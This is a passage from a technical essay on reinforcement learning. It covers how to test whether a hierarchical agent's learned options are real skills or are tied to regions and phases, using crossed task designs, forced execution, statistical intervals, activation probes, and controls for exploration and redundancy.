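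In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety agents need in their training levels to learn the true goal. They call a level distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for a substitute goal, such as "go to the corner", is not best for the true goal, such as "go to the cheese". They trained agents in three grid worlds with different shares of distinguishing levels. With ordinary random sampling, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal in two of the worlds, and about 1% in the third.

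Their theory explains why a small share of distinguishing levels may have no effect. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails on all of these levels but is perfect on the rest loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If learning only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return, it can settle on that policy when $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For example, if 1% of the training tasks put a key in the right room, an agent that fails all of them loses at most 0.01. The exact thresholds probably won't carry over to options, since the experiments measured which goal a flat agent pursued.

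A sensible design would train separate agents with 0%, 1%, 10% and 50% crossed tasks, then test them on the same set with learning turned off. The first group would show what the original training produces, and the others would show how much variety the method needs. Experimenters should count how many levels of each kind the agents actually train on, because some methods choose levels where the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried several methods of this kind in a maze where only 1% of levels were distinguishing. Agents trained with any of these methods learned the true goal, while agents trained on randomly sampled levels did not.

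The agents with no crossed training may fail just because a key on the right makes the input unfamiliar. An experimenter can check this by leaving a spare key there while the agent does a familiar task. If the agent performs badly on that task too, the unfamiliar input is at least part of the problem.

### How well existing environments separate the explanations

The standard four-room grid is a poor test because it requires only one behaviour, walking. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Jong, Hester and Stone (2008) start the agent in the upper-left room and put the goal near the lower-right corner, so the agent also tends to reach each room at a particular stage. They presume that earlier researchers chose the grid because it suits temporal abstraction, with doorways as obvious subgoals. Random starts and goals would separate rooms from stages, but adding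 a second behaviour would require new objects. The Y-shaped maze in *Flexible Option Learning* (2021) has a similar limitation, since moving the goal from the left arm to the right changes the agent's destination but not its behaviour or the order of events.

Dietterich's taxi task is simple but works well for this purpose. Passengers get in and out at the same four locations, so behaviour and place vary separately, and an experimenter can hold out some of the 16 pairs of starting point and destination. The taxi also drives to each location both with and without a passenger, which makes the task a good test of navigation options. Only picking up and dropping off remain tied to a stage. Adding a second passenger would fix this in the same way as the second key. The version in *Going Beyond State-Reaching* has eight destinations and gives the agent images, so an experimenter could also vary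 appearance.

Door Key, from the MiniGrid collection, always puts the key on the agent's side of the locked door, even though the rest of the layout varies. Fetching the key is therefore tied to that side and to the first stage of the task. Modest changes to the grid could produce the two-key tasks above.

Object-Rooms, from *Option Transfer and SMDP Abstraction with Successor Features* (2021), partly separates skills from regions and phases. It has a row of rooms joined by doors, and in one version each of the first three rooms contains a key. The agent fetches keys and opens doors in several rooms and at several stages, so an option for fetching should be distinguishable from an option for one room or stage. But the agent reaches the rooms in order, so an option for the third room would look the same as an option for the third stage. Making the agent go back for a key would separate them.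 Lightworld's rooms are also in a row, but only some contain a key, so at least fetching and opening don't always alternate.

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, behaviour, place and stage nearly coincide. *Creativity of AI* (2021) describes how the player has to climb down the ladders to a key worth 100 points, then return to the platform and open a door worth 300. An option that runs on the way to the key could represent fetching, the lower part of the room or the first stage. Later rooms can serve as held-out places, and Lintunen and Machado used them to test two of their options. However, those rooms differ from the first in layout, appearance and enemies at once, so it is hard to know why an option fails there.

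Other Atari games have the same problem. Lintunen and Machado show three options from Pitfall!: one travels left across a deadly puddle, one travels right over holes, and one goes underground. Each option has its own direction and part of the game, and the first two also have their own obstacles. Atari games appeal to researchers partly because their designers wanted to entertain players rather than suit an experiment, but this also meant the designers had no reason to separate behaviours from places. Experimenters can partly make up for this by starting options from saved game states, for instance by putting the left-going option in front of a hole.

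Procedurally generating a game's levels does not guarantee a crossed design. All 100,000 CoinRun training levels had the coin at the same end. Keys and Chests is more promising, because the agent can collect several keys before opening a chest, and both are scattered through a maze. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained with twice as many chests as keys and then faced twice as many keys as chests. They had learned to collect as many keys as possible. Reversing the ratio exposes this wrong goal. But an agent with that goal could still have an excellent option for fetching keys, so a test of options would also need to vary where and when the agent fetches them.

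One of Harvey and colleagues' Craftax datasets may be the closest match to the eight combinations. In it, an expert collects wood twice and stone twice, in any order, in a newly generated world each time. There are six possible orders, so both behaviours occur early and late, and they don't have to alternate. Some confounding remains because wood comes from trees and stone from rock, so each behaviour has its own surroundings.

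Recent robotics benchmarks hold out combinations of tasks from training. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) introduces RoboCombine, which trains policies on single tasks and tests them on 19 ordered pairs, with 20 attempts at each. A policy succeeds only if it completes both tasks in the right order. The second task starts from wherever the first left the robot, so success is good evidence that a behaviour does not depend on coming first. Testing each pair in both orders would help show whether a failure comes from the behaviour or from its place in the sequence.

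In the tabletop benchmarks of *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026), demonstrations pair operations only with objects of the same colour, and the tests use the remaining combinations. Every scene contains the same objects in varying positions, which controls for appearance and place. But the operations always come in the same order, so picking something up still always happens at the start. *TGPO* (2026) changes the order of events by merging parts of existing household tasks into longer ones. It also merges their original scenes, so each behaviour may still occur in familiar surroundings.

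In RoboCombine and the tabletop benchmarks, written instructions also name the behaviours the robot should carry out. A good score therefore shows that a policy can reuse behaviours people have already defined. But an agent that discovers its own options has no such labels, and it could do well on the same tasks with options divided by place or stage.

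## Examining the options of a trained agent

Crossed tasks make it possible to tell a skill from an option tied to a region or phase, but the agent's score on them is not enough. An experimenter also has to examine each option individually. The tests below start with records of what the agent does, then move on to interventions that change its behavior. The records are easy to collect and help the experimenter decide which interventions are worth running.

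The experimenter should first freeze the agent, so that its options cannot change between tests, and fix how randomly it acts. Otherwise, two options could seem to differ in ability only because one acted more randomly. Liu and Jing turned off exploration inside the options of every agent they evaluated, including agents that had explored during training.

### Usage and duration

The simplest record logs which option runs at each step, the room and stage, and whether the selector has just made a choice. Choices and steps need separate counts. On the path through the two-room grid, blue accounts for half of the selector's choices but 60% of the steps.

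The mutual information scores for place and stage are calculated from these counts. The counts also show when one option dominates, like the one that Chunduru and Precup found running 88% of the time. But they show only where and when the selector uses each option, not what the option can do.

An option's duration can also mean either the time until it stops or the time until a different option takes over. If the blue option's termination function has collapsed, blue may stop after every step, and the selector may pick it twelve times in a row. A picture of the path would look the same as if blue had run once for twelve steps.

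The distribution of an option's durations gives a clue to what makes it stop. If it has a fixed chance $p$ of stopping at each step, the probability that it lasts $k$ steps is $p(1-p)^{k-1}$, wherever it starts. If blue stops when it opens the door, its duration should depend on how much it has left to do. It would need twelve steps from the start of the episode but eight from the cell with the key. Such a difference could rule out a simple timer, but an option that stops at the edge of the left room would show almost the same pattern.

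### Different actions in the same state

Next, the experimenter can give two options the same state and compare the actions they would take. One measure of the difference is

$$D(s) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \bigl|\pi_{\text{blue}}(a \mid s) - \pi_{\text{orange}}(a \mid s)\bigr|,$$

which is 0 if the options have identical action probabilities and 1 if they never choose the same action. If blue moves down with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, while orange does so with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is 0.7.

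The comparison should cover states where the selector would choose only one of the options, or neither. If $D$ is close to 0 everywhere, the options are copies of each other, so there is little point in looking for a separate skill in each.

A large difference between options is much weaker evidence. The blue option and the orange option will differ in the left room if blue is competent there and orange pushes against the wall. Two real skills can also agree in many states, because the key and the door may lie in the same direction. Where the options differ is more informative. If one fetches keys and the other opens doors, they should differ most, in both rooms, where the key and the door lie in opposite directions.

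### Forced execution

Forced execution is the most direct test of what an option can do, because it doesn't depend on when the selector would use the option. It has four steps:

1. Write down the effect, the starting states and a time limit before running anything.
2. Load a starting state and run the option from it, whatever the selector would have chosen.
3. Ignore the termination function, and record whether the effect occurs within the time limit.
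4. Repeat from the same states with other options, and then with the original option's termination switched back on.

Disabling termination matters most for options that stop at random. If getting down a ladder takes 20 decisions, even a perfect option with Wayfarer's 0.2 chance of stopping after each decision would last long enough only about 1.4% of the time ($0.8^{19}$). An experimenter who left termination on would probably conclude that the option couldn't get the agent down a ladder.

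Running the option with termination disabled tests what the intra-option policy can do given enough time, while leaving termination on tests what the selector gets from choosing the option once. An option might do well on the first test and badly on the second. The agent may also reach the bottom of the ladder and then walk off a ledge, so the experimenter should also record what happens after the effect.

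The starting states should come in matched pairs that differ only in the factor under test. To test whether blue depends on place, the experimenter could put the key four cells below the agent in the left room for one start, and use the same arrangement of key, walls and door in the right room for the other. To test whether it depends on stage, they could keep the room and positions the same but have another door already open in one start. Exact matches are seldom possible in a commercial game, but the experimenter can at least match the distance to the object and the number of hazards on the way.

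### An option that may descend ladders

Suppose an agent has learned an option in one room of a platform game, and the option seems to take the player down the ladder. The experimenter counts a run as a success if the player is standing at the foot of a ladder within 60 decisions. She makes the agent follow the option from 100 positions in the training room, and it succeeds from 92. She then uses 100 positions in rooms the agent has never seen, where a randomly chosen option succeeds from 10. The ladder option might succeed from 88 of these new positions, or from 12.

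With $n$ independent starts and a success rate of $\hat p$, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

| Option and rooms | Successes in 100 starts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder option, training room | 92 | 85% to 96% |
| Ladder option, unseen rooms, good result | 88 | 80% to 93% |
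| Ladder option, unseen rooms, bad result | 12 | 7% to 20% |
| Random option, unseen rooms | 10 | 6% to 17% |

With 88 successes, the ladder option beats the random one by 78 percentage points (interval 67 to 85). Its success rate is 4 points lower than in the training room, but the interval for this drop is −5 to 13, so there may be no drop. This is strong evidence that the option can descend ladders in new places, and it would be reasonable to call it a skill within this game. The test shows whether the option depends on the stage of the game only if the starts also vary in stage.

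With 12 successes, the option leads the random option by 2 percentage points (interval −7 to 11), and its success rate is 80 points lower than in the training room. It isn't a general skill for descending ladders. It may follow a memorised route or respond only to ladders of a certain colour. The unfamiliar rooms may also disrupt everything the agent does, which the experimenter can check by testing a simpler ability there, such as walking left.

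The option should also succeed more often than a policy that always pushes the joystick in one direction. If every trial starts at the top of a ladder, always pushing down will succeed nearly every time, so the experimenter should start the player a few moves to the side of the ladder.

The intervals are too narrow if results within a room tend to be alike. Suppose the 88 successes came from five rooms with 20 starts each. The option might have succeeded from every start in four rooms and from only eight in the fifth. If results from the same room have a correlation of $\rho$ and each room has $m$ starts, the 100 starts are worth only about

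$$\frac{100}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 20$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is 9.5, and the interval around 88% widens to between 57% and 98%. With five starts in each of 20 rooms it would be 33, and the interval would be 73% to 95%. Adding rooms is therefore much more useful than adding starts in the same rooms.

A table like this one would show how reliably Wayfarer's options work in unseen rooms, for which Lintunen and Machado gave no success rates.

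### Removing or replacing an option

Forced execution tests the option on its own, so the experimenter also needs to measure what it contributes to the agent. One way is to remove the option from the selector's choices and see how much the return falls. If the two-room agent loses the blue option, and the orange option can only push against the wall, the return will fall from 0.83 to 0.

If performance falls sharply when blue is removed, the agent depends on blue in this task, but the fall would be just as large if blue were only a controller for the left room. A small fall shows that the agent can do the task without blue, perhaps because another option does the same thing. The selector may also choose poorly from a set of options it was not trained on. Training a new selector for the remaining frozen options would remove that problem, although the agent might then find a different solution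 to the task.

Replacing an option can be more informative. The experimenter could write a short program that fetches the key, opens the door and stops, and have the selector call it instead of blue. If the agent does as well as before, fetching the key and opening the door is all it needs from blue in this task. If it does worse, blue was probably also doing something else, such as leaving the agent where orange works best.

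The experimenter can also replace blue in only some situations. In the two-key tasks, the program could take over only when blue would fetch a key in the right-hand room. A rise in return would show that blue is weak there, and comparing it with the rise from replacing blue in the left-hand room would show whether the weakness depends on the room. This method still tests blue only in situations where the selector calls it.

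### Changing one feature of the scene

When forced execution shows that an option works in some places but not others, changing the scene can help explain why. For the blue option, the experimenter might move the key, then put it back and change the floor colour. If the option fetches keys, the agent should go to the key's new position, and the floor colour should not affect its behaviour.

Many researchers have instead used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's output, often by blurring each part in turn and measuring how much the output changes. A bright patch around a ladder does not by itself show that the agent has learned about ladders. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about the behaviour of game-playing agents that were based on saliency maps, and only three came with any further experimental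 evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested some plausible claims themselves. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks, saliency maps highlighted a gap in the bricks. This seemed to fit the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at such gaps to get the ball behind the wall. But the saliency depended on where the gap was. When they moved the bricks sideways, the gap became less salient when it was on the left and more salient when it was on the right, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the original pattern. The original map was therefore poor evidence that the agent could recognise and use gaps in general.

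Atrey and colleagues experimented with an agent playing Amidar, a maze game. The agent's saliency maps highlighted the displayed score, which rises during a game and so roughly indicates how far the game has got. A feature like this could easily tie an option to a stage. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. These changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed much the same, so the maps couldn't show which changes would matter. An experimenter who suspects that an option is phase-bound could freeze the score in this way and repeat the forced execution.

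Changing the game's internal state is better than painting over the screen, because the game then draws an image that could occur in play. But the change can affect more than the experimenter intended. Moving the key, for example, also changes its distance from the agent. If blue then fails, the experimenter should try other positions at the same distance before concluding that blue depends on the key's position.

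Changing one feature at a time can miss features that can substitute for each other. Suppose the ladder option succeeds 90% of the time if the agent can see the ladder's rungs, the gap in the floor above the ladder, or both, and 10% of the time if it can see neither. Hiding either feature alone doesn't change the success rate, so both seem irrelevant.

A Shapley value accounts for overlap between features by averaging each feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. If either of two features raises the success rate by 80 points on its own, and adding the other has no further effect, each gets a value of 40. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* uses single substitutions in its two grid worlds but approximates Shapley values for Montezuma's Revenge, where features may not contribute independently. With only a handful of features, an experimenter could test every combination.

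### Place, stage and subgoal in the activations

Maps of a network's internal activations can also mislead. In *Graying the Black Box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor studied DQN, a flat agent that learns to play Atari games from the screen. They mapped the agent's states so that those with similar activations lay close together, and found clusters that the agent entered and left in regular ways, much as a hierarchical agent might start and stop an option. DQN has no options, so similar clusters in a hierarchical agent don't show that the hierarchy has learned skills. A flat agent trained on the same task might well produce the same clusters.

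A linear probe gives a more precise result than a map. It is a classifier that predicts something, such as the agent's room or subgoal, from a weighted sum of activations. If keys are always in the left room, a probe for "fetching a key" can succeed by detecting the room, so the experimenter should test the probe on combinations of place, stage and subgoal that were not in its training data.

The part of the network that the probe uses also matters. In Wayfarer, all the options share one encoder, which turns the screen into a list of features, and they differ only in the parts that follow it. The encoder's output for a given screen is the same whichever option is running, so a subgoal decoded from that output could belong to any of them. If a network receives the option as input, the experimenter can hold the screen fixed, switch options, and check whether the decoded subgoal changes.

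Even a very accurate probe does not show that the agent uses the information the probe decodes. A network that receives the whole screen will often represent which room the agent is in, whether or not its choice of action depends on the room. To test for that dependence, the experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the agent acts differently.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a flat agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict how the agent would next step onto each square and in which direction it would next push a box off that square. The probes predicted this far better from the agent's activations than from the board itself, so the agent had probably already computed some of this information.

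They then built levels with a short route and a long one, and added vectors from the probes to the activations to make the agent plan the long route. When they did this at the last of the network's three layers, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the levels designed to test its own path, and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of those designed to test the box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. This is good evidence that the agent uses these plans. The random results for the agent's own path had a standard deviation of about 38 points across five vectors, so a single random vector could have given a very misleading baseline.

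Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, located such plans more precisely in a similar Sokoban agent. They identified 59 channels, or sheets of activations covering the board, that seemed to hold planned routes, and 37 that did not. Clearing the stored contents of the 59 route channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Clearing more channels could do more damage regardless of their contents, so the researchers also cleared 37 randomly chosen route channels, which caused a 41.3% drop. Experiments that remove part of an option's network also need to control for how much they remove.

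Subgoals can also be reusable in a network that has no options. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. The locations and walls moved between tasks. In a grid world, probes could decode the current subgoal from the network's activations, so the researchers trained a small controller for each subgoal, which changed those activations so that the network headed for that colour. Switching the controllers on in the right order let the network complete longer tasks with new orders of subgoals at a high success rate, both in the grid world and with a simulated four-legged robot.

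This comes much closer to showing a skill than a probe does, because each controller worked in new layouts and at new stages. It also shows that reusable subgoals can develop in a network trained only to predict what comes next. So if an experimenter finds such subgoals inside an agent with options, the options may not have produced them.

The best layer for decoding a subgoal isn't always the best layer for changing it. In the grid world, the probes worked well from the middle of the network to its end, but the controllers worked best near the middle. Bush and colleagues found something similar. Their probes did about equally well at all three layers, but the success rate for changing the box's route rose from 56.2% at the first layer to 80.6% at the last.

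An intervention that doesn't change an agent's behaviour is hard to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes 456 attempts to make a language model act as if it or its goal were elsewhere in a grid, by copying activations from one situation to another. None of them changed the model's action. However, the experimenters changed only one layer at a time, so the model might still have used the position if several layers represented it at once.

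A good test for blue would be to change the activations so that they represent the key in the opposite corner of the room. If blue represents its subgoal as the key's position, it should walk to the empty corner. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) recommends comparing such a change with no change, a random change and a change aimed at the wrong target. The strength of the change also needs care, because *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that these interventions can activate unintended features.

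The experimenter should also let blue keep running after the change. As *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, one altered action affects the situation in which an agent makes its later decisions. A complete walk to the empty corner would be much harder to explain as coincidence than a single step towards it.

### How these tests can give the wrong verdict

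An option may fail only because the experimenter started it in an impossible state. In the two-room grid, the agent is never without the key while the door is open, so blue has had no chance to learn what to do in that state. New rooms are still a fair test if the starting states are possible under the game's rules. Many Atari agents also receive the last few frames as input, so if the player jumps suddenly between rooms, the input will combine frames that don't belong together. It is safer to steer the player into the new room with ordinary actions and then give the option control.

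An agent can fail to use a good option because its selector chooses poorly. With eight options, Liu and Jing's selector chose an option that would take a wrong action in 42.7% of states even though another option would have taken a right one. So if an agent never uses its ladder option in new rooms, the option may still be good, and forcing the agent to execute it would show whether it is.

A skill can also be spread over two options. One might descend ladders approached from the left, and the other ladders approached from the right. Each would succeed from about half of the starts and look mediocre on its own. The experimenter can therefore count the starts from which at least one of them succeeds. If there are 90 out of 100, the pair has the skill. Two unrelated options that each succeed by chance in 10% of cases would together succeed in only about 19%. If one option walks to the ladder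 and the other climbs down it, neither will succeed alone, so the experimenter also has to run options one after the other. With ten options, there are 90 ordered pairs to try.

If an experimenter chooses labels after seeing the results, almost any option can look like a skill. Suppose the experimenter runs ten options from 20 starts each and checks for 20 possible effects, such as "reaches a ladder" or "ends up on the left". If each effect occurs by chance in 10% of runs, the probability that a given effect occurs in at least five of an option's 20 runs is about 4.3%. Among the 200 combinations of option and effect, we would expect eight or nine to reach five occurrences by chance. The experimenter can use one set of rooms to choose labels, but then needs to fix them and count successes in a different set.

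Finally, agents trained in the same way with different random seeds can learn different options. Testing one agent from a hundred starts gives a lot of evidence about that agent but very little about the method that trained it. Taufeeque and colleagues analysed one network closely and then found the same kinds of structure in four others. An experimenter can do the same with options, but should match them across agents by what they do, because option 9 in one agent need not do the same thing as option 9 in another. Even if four out of five agents have an option that passes the ladder test, the 95% interval for how often the method produces one runs from 38% to 96%.

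## Finding out why a hierarchical agent does better

A hierarchical agent may beat a flat one even if none of its options would pass a test for being a skill. Compared with the flat agent, it has more parameters, explores differently, sticks with its choices for longer and learns from different updates. It also has other policies to fall back on when one fails. Any of these differences could raise the score, so each needs its own control.

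| Possible cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better exploration | Train a flat agent on the hierarchical agent's experience, or give it a good exploration method of its own | The flat agent catches up |
| Extra capacity | Enlarge the flat agent until it has as many parameters | The flat agent catches up |
| Easier optimisation | Keep the experience the same and improve the flat agent's updates | The flat agent catches up |
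| Longer commitment | Keep all the options, but force them to stop after every step | The hierarchical agent loses its lead |
| Redundancy | Repair whatever makes individual options fail, then vary their number | Extra options stop helping |

More than one cause can apply, in which case each control will close only part of the gap.

### More options without better options

Liu and Jing used the controls for commitment and redundancy to explain why option-critic agents do better in four rooms when they have more options. They trained 350 agents per condition and froze them. They then turned off random actions inside the options and used the exact rules of the grid to calculate the expected number of steps to the goal, averaged over all 103 starting cells. Episodes end after 1,000 steps, so an agent that never reaches the goal scores 1,000.

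In one set of runs, the agent lost one point per step. The results are averages over five versions of the grid, from one where every move worked as intended to one where half of the moves sent the agent to a random cell. Going from one option to eight cut the expected number of steps from 962.5 to 117.4. When Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after each step, the same change cut it from 963.2 to 122.5. The gain was almost the same, so longer commitment to an option does not explain it.

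### How an option gets stuck

The cause lay inside the options. Option-critic's intra-option policies turn a table of preferences $w_o(s,a)$ into probabilities with a softmax:

$$\pi_o(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{w_o(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{w_o(s,b)/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy favours the action with the highest preference. Liu and Jing kept the original settings, which are a temperature of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.25. Suppose an option has four equally likely actions in some state, and the one it tries seems better than its average by an amount $A$. The update widens the gap between that action's preference and the others by $0.25A$. Dividing by the temperature turns this into $250A$, so the action's new probability is

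$$\frac{e^{250A}}{e^{250A} + 3}.$$

A single update raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.71 when $A = 0.008$, and to about 0.999 when $A = 0.032$. At a temperature of 1, the second update would have raised it to only 0.2515. In the two-room grid, one wasted step after the door opens changes the return by about 0.009, so an estimation error of that size would be enough to make an option strongly favour a wrong move.

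The option then has little chance of recovering. Each update is proportional to the difference between the action the option took and the average action under its policy, which is almost zero when it nearly always takes the same action. Taking a different action could still change the policy, but the option almost never does. Early in training, the value estimates are close to arbitrary, so the action the option settles on is too.

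Liu and Jing call this failure policy necrosis. An option is necrotic in a state if it has committed to an action there that no optimal policy would take. When every step has the same penalty, the optimal actions are those that bring the agent closer to the goal, and 65 of the 103 states have two of them. With the original reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, Liu and Jing counted an option as necrotic if it gave the optimal actions a combined probability below 1%.

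To test whether a lack of exploration was responsible, Liu and Jing trained agents with the original reward for 500 episodes, then copied each one, including the state of its random number generator. For the remaining 500 episodes, one copy trained as before while the other took a random action in a tenth of its steps. They then gave both copies the same test, without random actions inside the options, so any difference had to come from what the copies had learned. In separate runs with the cost per step, they used exploration either throughout training or not at all, and forced the options to stop after every step.

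| Number of options | Goal reward, no exploration inside options | Goal reward, exploration from episode 500 | Cost per step, no exploration | Cost per step, exploration throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

With one option and the goal reward, all 350 agents improved, and they performed about as well as agents with eight options and no exploration. This is strong evidence that the extra options had been making up for the lack of exploration. It also rules out capacity as the main cause, because the best agents had the fewest parameters. Once the options explored, adding more of them tended to reduce performance, probably because each one got a smaller share of the training and the selector had more policies to distinguish.

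### Redundant coverage

Extra options helped the agents that did not explore because their options failed in different places. In the version with the most random jumps and a penalty per step, a typical option was necrotic in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. Liu and Jing divided the states into three groups: states where every option was necrotic, states where the selector missed a usable option, and states where it chose a usable one.

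| Number of options | No usable option | Usable option missed | Usable option chosen | Expected steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% | 959.5 |
| 2 | 36.5% | 17.6% | 45.9% | 875.8 |
| 4 | 15.5% | 32.9% | 51.6% | 509.4 |
| 8 | 3.9% | 42.7% | 53.4% | 220.5 |

This split shows whether a failure comes from the options or the selector. As the number of options grew, most of the states that had lacked a usable option gained one, but the selector failed to choose it. By eight options, the selector was the main source of error.

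The expected number of steps fell by 77%, although the selector chose a usable option in only 12 percentage points more of the states, probably because a wrong choice is much less serious when the agent has an alternative. An agent with only one option can be stuck until the episode ends if that option pushes it against a wall. With eight options, the selector still chooses at random in a tenth of its decisions. If half of the options would move the agent away from the wall, it should escape after about 20 decisions on average.

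How much another option helps therefore depends on how often it fails in the same states as the others. If eight options failed independently, each in 59.4% of states, all of them would fail together in $0.594^8$, or 1.5%, of states. They actually failed together in 3.9%, the rate expected from about 6.2 independent options. In the runs with the goal reward, the eight options were equivalent to only about 4.1 independent ones. Rewarding options for being different might raise these equivalent numbers, but it would improve coverage of the current task whether or not any option became a skill.

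### Why learning when to stop did not help

Liu and Jing also proved that, under certain assumptions, option-critic's way of learning when to stop an option is of little use. The termination gradient pushes an option towards continuing only if its value $Q(s,o)$ is strictly greater than the value $V(s)$ of choosing again. If the selector and this test use the same estimates, and $V(s)$ is the value of the best option, then no option's value can exceed $V(s)$. The learned rule therefore stops every option at every step, exactly as a fixed rule of always stopping would.

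The rule can do harm if the selector and the test use different values. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options in a single state. The good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0, while the bad option always gives 1/2. Each option has two actions with the same reward distribution, and the agent starts by trying each of the four actions once. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option give 0, so the agent estimates that option's value at 0.

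Suppose the selector adds a bonus to options that the agent has seldom tried. It will eventually choose the good option, but the agent is still running the bad one, and the termination test doesn't include the bonus. The test compares 1/2 with 0, so the bad option continues. The agent never tries the good option again and loses an average of 1/4 at every later step. If options always stopped, the selector could correct the mistake, and the total loss would grow only logarithmically with time. The rule is unreliable but not always harmful, since Liu and Jing also give an example in which blocking the selector keeps the agent from trying a worse option.

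This is consistent with an older theorem by Sutton and colleagues, which shows that interrupting options can improve an agent. The theorem assumes exact values and a fixed selector, but an agent that is still learning has neither.

The experiments are less clear-cut than the abstract's claim that learned termination "contributes nothing". With the goal reward and two options, agents with learned termination took 12% to 24% fewer steps late in training than agents whose options always stopped, in all five versions of the grid. With four options, the two were within about 5% of each other, and with eight, agents with learned termination took 11% to 37% more steps. Liu and Jing explain that the selector has more to explore when there are more options, so the termination rule has more exploration to block.

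The proof also does not show whether commitment is useful. If learned options already stop at nearly every step, as they did for Johnson and Weitzenfeld's robot without a margin, forcing them to stop at every step removes almost no commitment. Deliberation costs and the Termination Critic use a different objective to train when options stop, so the proof does not cover them. An experimenter who wants to test commitment should first check that the options last several steps.

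### How far a small grid carries

The most convincing parts of this study required listing the acceptable actions in every state, which is possible in a small grid but not in an Atari game. For larger environments, Liu and Jing suggest comparing the options with a separately trained policy, but any errors in that policy would then affect the conclusion.

They repeated the exploration experiment with neural networks in two continuous versions of the same four rooms. With one option and no added exploration, agents took an average of 977 and 970 steps late in training. Adding random actions reduced this to 299 and 250, and a bonus for keeping the policy random reduced it to 207 and 156. One version used a temperature of 0.5, so the failure does not require an extremely low temperature. The comparison of stopping rules was much less certain with networks. With eight options, agents with learned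 termination took 29% fewer steps in one version and 16% more in the other, and the 95% intervals for both differences included zero.

This evidence comes from one algorithm, one floor plan and one behaviour, walking to a fixed goal. Repairing exploration solved the task because random single steps are enough to find that goal. They are not enough in Montezuma's Revenge, where the flat agents that Lintunen and Machado used for comparison scored 0, so options may well do something there that a simple repair could not. I expect the diagnosis to apply to other option-critic agents that explore little inside their options, and much less to methods such as Wayfarer.

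### Earlier attempts to find the cause

Researchers had found long before this that hierarchies were being credited with improvements that had another cause. In 2008, Jong and colleagues tested a common way of discovering options, which learns the options' policies through experience replay, or repeated updates from stored experience. Three agents first learned without options for 20 episodes in four rooms. One then used replay to learn options for reaching the four doorways, another continued as before, and the third replayed its experience the same number of times as the first without creating any options. The agent with options improved sharply compared with the one that continued as before, but the agent that only used replay improved just as much.

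Jong and colleagues also found that good options can slow learning. From the first episode, their next agent had perfect options for reaching each doorway, and it did worse than a flat agent. The goal was at least five steps from any doorway, and each time the agent tried an option at random, it went back to a doorway. Choosing at random from four moves and four options, the agent would pick five moves in a row only once in 32 attempts, and most of those sequences don't reach the goal. When they removed the options from the goal's room, or introduced them only after 20 episodes, the agent learned faster than the flat one.

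An option that works everywhere is the kind we would most readily call a skill, yet here it did more harm than the same option restricted to three rooms. A low score is therefore no better than a high one as evidence of whether an agent's options are skills.

The effect of the options also depended on how the agent explored. Jong and colleagues gave some agents very high initial value estimates, which make an agent try everything before it settles on a policy. Options then made no difference, even when one of them led straight to the goal from anywhere, because the agents still had to rule out all the other choices. Replacing moves with options, instead of adding options to them, also sped up learning. An agent restricted to options outside the goal's room and to moves inside it had to learn about far fewer of the grid's 104 states. It learned roughly as fast as the earlier agent that could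 use moves everywhere and options outside that room.

In 2019, Nachum and colleagues studied harder tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a U-shaped maze, push a block out of its way, or push a small block to a target, either in the open or in a maze. Their main hierarchical agent chose a nearby position every ten steps, and a lower-level policy moved the robot toward it. They also tested a version with options. Flat agents made almost no progress on any of the four tasks.

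One experiment separated exploration from learning by training a flat agent alongside the hierarchical one and taking 30% of the flat agent's training data from the hierarchical agent's experience. The flat agent learned from rewards summed over three steps, which help information about a reward reach earlier states faster. It did about as well as the hierarchical agent on three tasks and slightly worse in the U-shaped maze. Summed rewards alone were not enough to match the hierarchical agent, so most of its advantage came from the experience the hierarchy collected.

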